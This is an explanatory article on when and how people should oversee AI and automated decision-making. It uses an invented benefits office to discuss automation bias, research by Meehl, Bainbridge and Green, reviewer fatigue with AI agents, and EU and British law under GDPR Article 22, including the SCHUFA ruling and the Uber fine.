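# Human oversight of AI decision-making: when and how people should stay involved

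## What human oversight of an automated decision is

Human oversight of an automated decision is the work people do to monitor a decision-making system, judge its outputs, and change or stop them when necessary. Public agencies, banks, hospitals, employers and police forces use such systems to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who do. Developers build some systems by fitting a statistical model to past cases, and others by writing fixed rules, such as an income threshold for a tax credit. Regulators often require a person to take part in the decision. What that person does matters, because someone can have the formal power to decide without examining anything.

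### An invented benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office decides 10,000 disability claims a year, about 40 each working day. An AI model reads the claim form, the medical reports and the claimant's earnings record, and returns a score from 0 to 100 with a recommendation to grant or refuse. A full investigation of every claim would show that the recommendation is wrong in 1,000 of them.

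If the office refuses every claimant who scores below 40 without anyone opening the file, those refusals are automated decisions, meaning software makes them without meaningful human involvement. The model provides decision support if a caseworker reads the file and the model's recommendation before deciding. In decision support, software scores, ranks or recommends, and a person formally decides.

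Decision support can become automated decision-making without any change to the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS relies on a press account and doesn't say how often officers disagreed with the tool, and frequent agreement could also mean that the tool was often right. The EDPS still advises organisations to treat a system as if it decided alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

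People can stand in several places around the same model, and the benefits office might fill all of them at once.

| Position | What the person does | Claims the person sees before the letter goes out |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A caseworker approves or changes each decision | All 10,000 |
| On the loop | Letters go out automatically, but a supervisor watches for unusual cases and can hold a letter | The few hundred she picks out |
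| Over the loop | A manager sets the score threshold, reads quarterly error figures and can withdraw the model | None |
| Appeal | An appeals officer reopens a refusal when the claimant objects | None |

The appeals officer sees individual cases in the most detail but sees the least of the system as a whole. By the time she reads the file of someone who was wrongly refused, that person has already gone without money. Many others who were wrongly refused will never object, and hardly anyone appeals against a wrongful grant. The caseworker reads claims one at a time, so she is unlikely to notice that the model refuses people with a particular diagnosis too often. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for at least three layers of oversight: real-time correction of single outputs, systemic review that can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance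 checks that enforce legal and contractual duties.

These positions leave open how much the person can alter. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, approach that question with an idea from the theory of computation, the oracle machine: a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and carries on with the answer. In their account the source is a person, and a question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. They separate three arrangements:

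- In trivial monitoring the program asks no real questions, and the person can only let it run or stop it. A caseworker whose screen offers "send" and "hold" is in this position.
- In endpoint action the program asks one real question, at the end, and the answer is the result. A caseworker who sets the award herself after reading the model's analysis acts at the endpoint.
- In involved interaction the program asks several real questions along the way. The caseworker might choose which medical evidence to request, see how the score changes, and then ask for more.

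Chiodo and colleagues see the most promise in involved interaction. They concede that it is hard to tell which arrangement an office really has, since software can collect a person's answers and ignore them.

### Terms for what reviewers do

A reviewer is a person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. The caseworker, the supervisor and the appeals officer are reviewers, but the manager who reads only quarterly figures is not.

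An override is a final decision that departs from the AI output. It is correct if the AI was wrong and harmful if the AI was right. If caseworkers override the model 500 times in a year, 300 times correctly and 200 times harmfully, the office's wrong decisions fall from 1,000 to 900. If 200 overrides were correct and 400 harmful, wrong decisions would instead rise to 1,200. The office could not tell from the override count alone whether overrides had reduced its errors.

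Two further terms describe how such totals compare. Suppose caseworkers would get 1,400 claims wrong without the model. If they get 1,200 wrong with it, that is human augmentation, because they do better than they would alone, although the office would make even fewer errors by using the model alone. If they get 900 wrong with it, that is human–AI synergy, because the combination makes fewer errors than either the caseworkers or the model alone.

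Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, a caseworker might confirm the refusal of a claim even though the hospital letter in front of her contradicts it. Experiments have measured this bias in radiologists, among others. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. After the model makes one embarrassing mistake, a caseworker might disregard it on every claim, including the kinds it judges better than she does. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability, avoids both errors.

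Rubber-stamping is formal approval by a person who does not examine the decision, as when a caseworker approves 40 letters in ten minutes without opening the files. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a daily target. A caseworker may distrust the model and still approve its decisions because there is no time to check them. The remedy depends on the cause, because training people to doubt the model will not help someone who has 15 seconds per letter.

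A referral is a rule for passing chosen cases from the system to a person. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts a caseworker when a claimant's declared income conflicts with income records. A seeded error is a known wrong output that managers place in the queue to test whether reviewers catch it.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

The EDPS distinguishes between "meaningful" and "effective" oversight, terms that organisations often use interchangeably. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality or a symbolic gesture. The person must be "empowered and positioned to monitor the system in a substantive way". Oversight is "effective" when human involvement tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable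 and more accountable.

The first definition mainly describes the person's role, and the second describes results. They overlap, since the EDPS includes better decisions in both, but the difference in emphasis is useful because a person can have a real role and still make decisions worse. The benefits office could give its caseworkers an hour per claim, full access to the file and the authority to disagree, and they could still make 400 harmful overrides for every 200 correct ones. An inspector can check much of the role by reading job descriptions and watching people work, but checking the effect requires knowing which decisions were right.

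Gaube and colleagues also judge effectiveness by results, meaning fewer and less severe harms, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve it. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to intervene on the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone. An office that promises "effective oversight" should be able to say which of these it means. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, so its definitions do not settle what counts as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

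### Meehl and the broken leg

People doubted human judgement in such decisions before software was involved. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to forecast what a person will do. A clinician can weigh the facts informally, or a statistical formula based on past cases can combine them. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, mostly about success in education, repeat offending and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to passages that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

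In one of those studies, which resembles modern decision support, fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 university students. Counsellors who knew the formula's forecast tended to do worse than the formula, although the difference was of borderline significance. But the formula's table helped the weak forecasters, who predicted as well as the good ones when they had it.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a meta-analysis from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules outperformed clinicians by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two performed about equally in 48%, and clinicians did substantially better in fewer than 6%.

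Meehl also gave the best-known argument for keeping a person involved. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero, while the table, which doesn't account for the injury, still gives 90%. Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things. He replied that someone should then count how often clinicians are right when they declare a case exceptional, and disregard their exceptions if they do worse than the table.

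Recht explains why the formula is so hard to beat on those terms. Among people with identical recorded data, the outcome occurs for some share q. A forecaster who has only that data must give them all the same probability p, and the penalty for each forecast is the squared error. The average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If 70 of 100 claimants with identical records meet the legal test for disability, a forecast of 0.7 for each claimant gives the lowest average penalty anyone can achieve from those records alone.

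A reviewer who only rereads the records the model used can therefore add little. She can add more if she finds a fact missing from those records, perhaps by phoning the claimant and learning that the scanner dropped the second page of a consultant's letter. She may also help when the formula is badly made or out of date, and Recht notes that statistical rules become outdated quickly as populations change. His last objection is that scoring by averages leaves out benefits that a doctor or judge may weigh for one individual, and that the person affected cares more about their own result than about the average.

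### Bainbridge and the operator's impossible task

Meehl compared people with formulas, while *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work left to people after automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied industrial process plants and included some examples from aircraft flight decks. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

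Operators do badly at both monitoring and taking over in an emergency, for reasons that have little to do with diligence. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice by the time an emergency demands unusual skill. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, he cannot check its decisions in real time. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge concluded that he "has been given an impossible task".

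Her remedies included regular practice at manual control or on a simulator, and computers that decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Not all of this applies to office work. A disability claim can wait until tomorrow, unlike a reactor fault, and deciding 20 claims a day keeps a caseworker busier than watching a display that rarely changes. The supervisor on the loop is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. Both the caseworker and the supervisor risk losing their skills, and caseworkers hired after the model arrives may never learn to assess a claim without it.

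### From one prediction to many steps

Meehl's clinicians and the caseworkers in the example judge a single output. AI agents carry out a task over many steps with little direction, so there are also intermediate steps to review. An agent in the benefits office might request hospital records, write to the claimant about a missing form, calculate the award, draft the letter and schedule the payment. If the agent fetched the records of another patient with the same name, a reviewer who saw only the letter would not see the error. If she had to approve every step instead, and each claim took 12 steps, the office would face 120,000 approvals a year, or 480 each working day.

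Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Agents produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them, and users who face repeated approval requests stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also contend that long use of AI weakens the critical thinking and domain skill that oversight needs. The evidence for this stronger claim is still early, and some of it consists of developers' own accounts of working with coding agents.

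Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, have named reviewer fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Several sources cited there favour choosing the form of oversight by the length and stakes of the task. For example, a person might review the agent's plan before it starts, or handle only actions that can't be undone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than their reviewers can keep up, and warns that this can persist unnoticed long before any particular failure. Until a failure occurs, the approval records would look much the same as if people had read everything.

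### The order of the work

An office that wants to avoid that position has several tasks to do in order. It first decides whether a person should stay involved in the decision at all, and finds out what the law requires where it operates, since European and British rules differ from those elsewhere. It then tests whether a reviewer improves the decisions, chooses when the reviewer acts, and gives reviewers the time, information and authority to disagree with the system. Before launch, the office tells the public what the system can and cannot do. Afterwards, it monitors both the reviewers and the model, reduces the reviewers' role where the results justify it, and responds when the system has caused harm.

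## Deciding whether a decision should keep a person

Before an office keeps a person in a decision, it needs to say what that person is there to do, or nobody can later tell whether they are doing it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) observes that lawmakers who call for a person rarely specify this. It also describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into this trap when they add a person to do something that software does badly and people do well. They forget that working alongside software changes the person's job, often into the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge found people do badly.

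### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person might have. The examples in the table come from the invented benefits office.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A caseworker grants a claim that the model wrongly recommended refusing |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff decide claims by hand during an outage |
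| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A caseworker explains a refusal so that the claimant can answer it |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | An officer hears the claimant before refusing her |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A named official is responsible for refusals |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | The office adds a "human review" box to its form |
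| Friction | Slow the process down | No refusal goes out until an officer releases it |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | A union agreement reserves final decisions for caseworkers |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A clerk types in the claimant's answers and explains the letter |

One person can fill several roles, but the roles require different powers. A caseworker who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions must understand how the system reached them but may not need the power to change them, and one who is there to take the blame only has to be present.

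Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are stand-ins. They also warn that professions tend to present job protection as error correction. Protecting jobs can be a legitimate aim, and Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a growing number of US bills that require a person in the loop, which unions regard as vital protection. But if a hospital keeps doctors in a decision to save their jobs and says the reason is safety, people are less likely to ask whether better software would be safer.

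Most of the other roles correspond to familiar arguments for keeping a person. Offices often buy software because they expect it to make fewer mistakes than its reviewer, so the hard test for each argument is whether it still holds in that case.

### Catching errors

The most common argument for keeping a person involved is that software makes mistakes and a person can catch them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that those people often did not check. If they didn't answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93% of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The state settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every fraud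 finding.

The difference favours reviewers, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. But almost half of the accusations that passed review were still false, so review protected people poorly, and the agency needed a better system more than it needed human approval.

The argument weakens as the system improves. The benefits model is wrong on 10% of claims. When a caseworker overrides its recommendations to grant or refuse, she reduces the number of errors only if the model was wrong on more than half of the claims she picks, which is more than five times its usual error rate. If that rate fell to 2%, the model would have to be wrong on her picks more than 25 times as often as usual.

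This requirement changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Let p be the chance that a recommended refusal is wrong, and suppose a wrongful refusal does r times as much harm as a wrongful grant. Overriding the refusal is worthwhile when p × r is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than 1/(1 + r). If a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful, the caseworker should override whenever the chance of error is above 20%. So even an office with an accurate model may have good reason to check refusals while issuing grants without review.

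Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collects evidence that reviewers usually cannot pick out the cases where they should step in. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions instead trusted risk scores too little, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so their review added bias. As an exception, Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse.

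### Handling unusual cases

A caseworker has a better chance if she has information the model lacks, as with the broken leg in Meehl's example. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example, in which software that estimates the risk of a treatment may be built on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. This reason for keeping a person applies even when the software is very accurate on average, because average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for a patient for whom one of its assumptions is false.

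Exceptions are easy to overuse, however, because every case is unusual in some respect. If caseworkers treat each one as an exception, the office loses the consistency it gained from the model. Meehl's remedy still applies, which is to count how often the declared exceptions turn out to be right.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and that this changes the nature of the decision. For example, a model that scores disability from prescriptions and hospital visits measures something narrower than whether a person can hold down a job. If Solove and Matsumi are right, it is not enough to reply that people make more errors than the model, because those errors may have been counted using the narrower measure. They also accept that people often review algorithmic output badly, so where their argument holds, it seems better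 to have a person decide from the start than check a score.

### Being heard

Some people object to automated decisions on grounds of dignity, even when the decisions are correct. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In the strong version, letting software decide something important about a person treats that person as an object, and a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weaker version, human decision-makers matter because they listen, take account of circumstances and can respond to objections.

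The strong version of the argument for keeping a person has a problem, because an officer who rubber-stamps refusals is also human. The weaker version is more useful to an office because somebody can check whether anyone listened. Neither version depends on the person being more accurate than the software.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that there should be any such general right. He considers four possible grounds for it and finds them all insufficient: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. On dignity, he points out that a hurried hearing can be humiliating. The official may dislike the claimant or air her failings in front of strangers, and some people would prefer an impersonal score. Human decisions can also be as hard to understand as a model's.

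Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that respects due process, privacy and equality. He thinks machines should not be used where there is no good measure of what they are meant to predict, or where the decision requires a moral judgement. His argument covers decisions by the state, so it doesn't settle what an employer or a bank owes people.

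Huq's proposal leaves out the need to correct mistakes in individual cases, as one of his own examples shows. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake emerged only when a conscientious official looked into it. A better system would make fewer such mistakes, but Taylor needed somebody to correct the one about her.

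### Making the decision open to challenge

To challenge a refusal, a claimant needs to know the real reason for it and reach someone who can change it. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person can often give a more satisfying explanation than software can. They cite a 2021 study in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. In that study, though, it mattered far more whether someone had collected the data for that particular decision or a third party had assembled it. A person's explanation can also be satisfying but false, because a caseworker who does not know why the model gave a low score may invent a plausible reason, and the claimant will then argue against the wrong thing.

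Appeals can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical example in which wealthy parents appeal against their children's deserved low grades and human reviewers wrongly raise them. The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose 400 refused claimants appeal, of whom 100 had valid claims and 300 did not. If the appeals officer corrects 80 of the wrongful refusals but also grants 90 of the invalid claims, the office's wrong decisions rise from 1,000 to 1,010. Correcting those 80 refusals may still justify the appeals, because a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful grant. But the office should also use appeals to find faults in the model, because correcting the model helps claimants who never appeal.

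However accurate the software becomes, some decisions will always be wrong, so people will need a way to challenge them. Providing one doesn't require a person to have made the original decision.

### Having someone answerable

People harmed by a decision want somebody to answer for it, and the reviewer is the easiest person to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, and so protect the technological system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

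Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. News reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

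Blaming the operator can leave the fault in place. In 2017, a confusing navigation system let the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain transfer steering control without realising it, and the ship collided with another, killing ten sailors. According to Crootof and colleagues, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the system.

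A case from police work is closer to the benefits office. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Green recounts that the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who used it, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have done better, but they had not chosen the system.

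Better software does not reduce the need for someone to be answerable for a decision. Crootof and colleagues say a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. A caseworker with 15 seconds per letter doesn't have the time and has little of the rest. The official who bought the model and set its threshold is a better choice, and she doesn't have to read each file to be answerable for the results.

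### Keeping the skill to take over

Someone must be able to decide claims if the model fails or the office has to withdraw it. Bainbridge showed that this is difficult because skills fade without use. This is a reason to keep people involved even when the system is very accurate, unless the service could stop for a week while engineers repair it.

Caseworkers can stay in practice by deciding a sample of the 10,000 claims without seeing the model's recommendations, so the need for practice doesn't justify sending them every claim. Approving the model's recommendations all day would do little to keep them in practice anyway.

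### Slowing irreversible acts

A person's slowness can be useful. Crootof and colleagues mention high-frequency trading, where requiring a person to approve each trade would remove the speed that makes some of the harm possible. In other settings, a delay helps only if something can happen during it. For example, a claimant who learns that the office intends to refuse her might send the missing page of a consultant's letter. If nobody contacts her or opens the file, the delay only postpones the refusal. Where only time is needed, a software timer is cheaper than an officer, and the delay is less likely to be cut short under pressure.

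*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) examines choices that close off other possible lives. Ji notes that researchers who study oversight usually ask whether the professional exercises sound judgement, and argues that they should also ask whether the person affected has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. A pause before an irreversible act should therefore give both that person and the reviewer time.

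### Cost, delay and inconsistency

If caseworkers spend half an hour on each of 10,000 claims a year, the office pays for 5,000 hours of work, or about three full-time posts. Claimants also wait longer for money they may need for rent. Caseworkers disagree with each other, so two people with nearly identical records can receive different answers.

The office can save time by having staff read only some files, such as those the model recommends refusing. At half an hour each, 3,000 recommended refusals would take 1,500 hours. Inconsistency is harder to remove. Green describes an old tension in public services between applying the same rules to everyone and responding to individual circumstances. Software doesn't resolve this tension. A model that undervalues one diagnosis harms every claimant who has it, whereas a harsh caseworker harms only the claimants whose files she handles.

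### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green's larger objection is that promising human review can make a bad system acceptable. He examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress the discretion of human decision-makers, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that they all rely on people being able to oversee the software's decisions, which people mostly can't do. The promise of review, he says, gives the public false comfort and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

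Green's example is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and it upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has to be good enough to do so. If an agency would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

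Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a high-stakes system before using it. It first asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would in his view violate rights even if the software were perfectly accurate, and no reviewer could cure that. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

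- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can decide mostly or entirely alone.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases people decide by default, and the agency adds the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

If people and software will work together, the agency tests the combination in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It publishes its reasoning and cannot use the system until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

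This would have stopped a system as bad as Michigan's, if anyone had tested it honestly. It would do less for a claimant with an unusual condition, because a council approves a system without seeing her file. Council approval could also become another source of false comfort. Most of Green's evidence concerns whether people correct errors, not whether claimants benefit from being heard, and he leaves open how far better design could improve reviewers' performance. But he seems right that an office should show that a system is fit to use before it discusses who will check it.

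The habit he criticised has persisted. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have on the decision, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect.

### Before the decision, on appeal, or in setting the criteria

Some reasons for involving a person still apply when the system is accurate, but they do not all require one at the same stage. A person has to act before the decision when relevant facts are missing from the records, when the case requires a moral judgement, or when the harm will be hard to undo. For example, winning an appeal does little to help a claimant who lost her home while waiting for it.

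An appeal is enough when the affected person can recognise the mistake and the office can correct it in time. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose involving people only when someone appeals. This saves reviewers from reading thousands of routine files, but, as Green points out, many people lack the means or the knowledge to ask for a review.

The people who set the criteria should decide other questions, such as how many wrongful refusals an office should accept to prevent one wrongful grant. A caseworker can't settle that one file at a time, and if caseworkers try, claimants will get different answers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. On that view, an office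 could let software sort claims and still be in control, as long as its managers can see the results and change the goals.

### Four questions and three decisions

An office can work through most of this with four questions:

- How badly would a wrong decision hurt someone?
- Could anyone undo it before the damage was done?
- Do people disagree about the criteria, or only about the facts?
- Would errors come to light without anyone looking for them?

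The risk of severe and irreversible harm is a reason to involve a person before the decision is made. If the criteria are disputed, people with public authority should set them, and sometimes a person should also judge the individual case. An appeals process won't find errors that stay hidden, so the office has to check for them itself.

| | Benefit refusal | Spam filter | Bail decision |
|---|---|---|---|
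| Severity | High for someone with no other income | Usually low | High: jail for the defendant, or a new crime against someone else |
| Reversibility | Back pay is possible, but it may come after an eviction | The user can retrieve the message | Nobody can give back days in jail |
| Disputed criteria | Partly, such as what counts as being unable to work | Little | Strongly: how much risk justifies jailing someone before trial |
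| Do errors come to light? | Wrongful refusals sometimes do, wrongful grants rarely | Often, if the user looks in the spam folder | Mistaken releases often do, mistaken detentions almost never |

Before sending the benefit refusal letter, the office should warn the claimant and have a caseworker read the file. It can let software grant clear claims, with checks on a sample. Claimants should also be able to appeal to an officer who can change the result, and a senior official should be accountable for the threshold.

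A spam filter doesn't need a person to review its decisions. Having strangers read private mail would do more harm than most filtering errors, and users can already correct those errors themselves. People still choose how strict the filter is, and they should test it on messages already known to be spam or legitimate, because a user who never opens the spam folder won't find a job offer that was filtered by mistake.

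Bail is the hardest of the three. An algorithm may well predict missed court dates or new arrests better than a judge does, and the evidence on overrides gives little reason to expect judges to correct its errors. The case for keeping the judge is that a defendant should have a hearing before losing her liberty, and that someone has to decide whether the predicted risk justifies jail, a moral question that can't be settled by prediction. A court could let software release low-risk defendants and require a judge for every detention. It would then have to check the judges' detentions as closely as the algorithm's predictions, because a defendant who is wrongly detained never gets the chance to show that she would have come back to court.

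## Finding out what European and British law require

An office in the European Union has two laws to consider. The GDPR already restricts automated decisions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will require developers and users of "high-risk" systems to arrange human oversight, but not before December 2027. Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions.

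### Five questions under Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. An office can test its own system with five questions:

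1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does software make it without meaningful human involvement?
3. Is its effect legal or similarly significant?
4. If so, does an exception apply?
5. Which safeguards must the office then provide?

Refusing a claimant money is plainly a decision, but it is harder to say whether a score counts as one if somebody else acts on it.

What counts as human involvement is more disputed. Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role in the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court took the same approach in 2023 in a case drivers brought against Uber. It found that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts. The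 benefits office also couldn't avoid Article 22 by having staff approve decisions without reviewing them.

Refusing a benefit has a legal effect because it settles what the claimant is entitled to. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of practices with "similarly significant" effects, automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. A spam filter rarely has either kind of effect.

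An organisation may still automate a significant decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and someone who needs the money to pay rent can hardly refuse consent freely, so the office would need a statute. Its model also uses medical reports, and Article 22 has a stricter rule for health data and other sensitive categories. Automated decisions may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

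An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute must contain suitable safeguards. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that handing over a complex formula is not enough, because the person needs to understand how the organisation used her data to reach the result.

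These safeguards operate after the decision and do not replace an exception. If no exception applies, offering an appeal will not make an automated refusal lawful.

### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

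In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on this argument in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making a decision. The applicant would then have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give, and SCHUFA would not have to give her one.

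The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose a private firm scored the benefits office's claims and recommended refusing 3,000 of them, and caseworkers refused 2,950. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the firm had in effect made those decisions. A better answer than defending the scores' accuracy would be evidence that caseworkers investigated each claim and reached their own view. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because the ruling depends on how much influence a score has.

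Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling if one of the exceptions applies. The Court expressed serious doubts that Germany's statute on scoring supplied one, but left the German court to decide. The Court did not explain how the "draws strongly" test works when the same office produces the score and makes the decision. The cautious course is to follow the EDPS and treat heavy reliance on a score as an automated decision.

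### Whether reform has changed Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package intended to simplify EU digital law. One change would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

The AI part of the package became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). It amends the AI Act but does not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In October 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described Article 22 as the rule that restricts automated decisions in the EU. An office should check whether the separate GDPR amendments have passed before relying on the contract exception.

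### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty so far under Article 22, fining Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically and telling drivers too little about it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

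The authority found that Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The software also suspended or permanently closed accounts when customers' ratings were too low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the decisions were found to be automated because there was a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect on drivers was significant because they could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

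Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It considers the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

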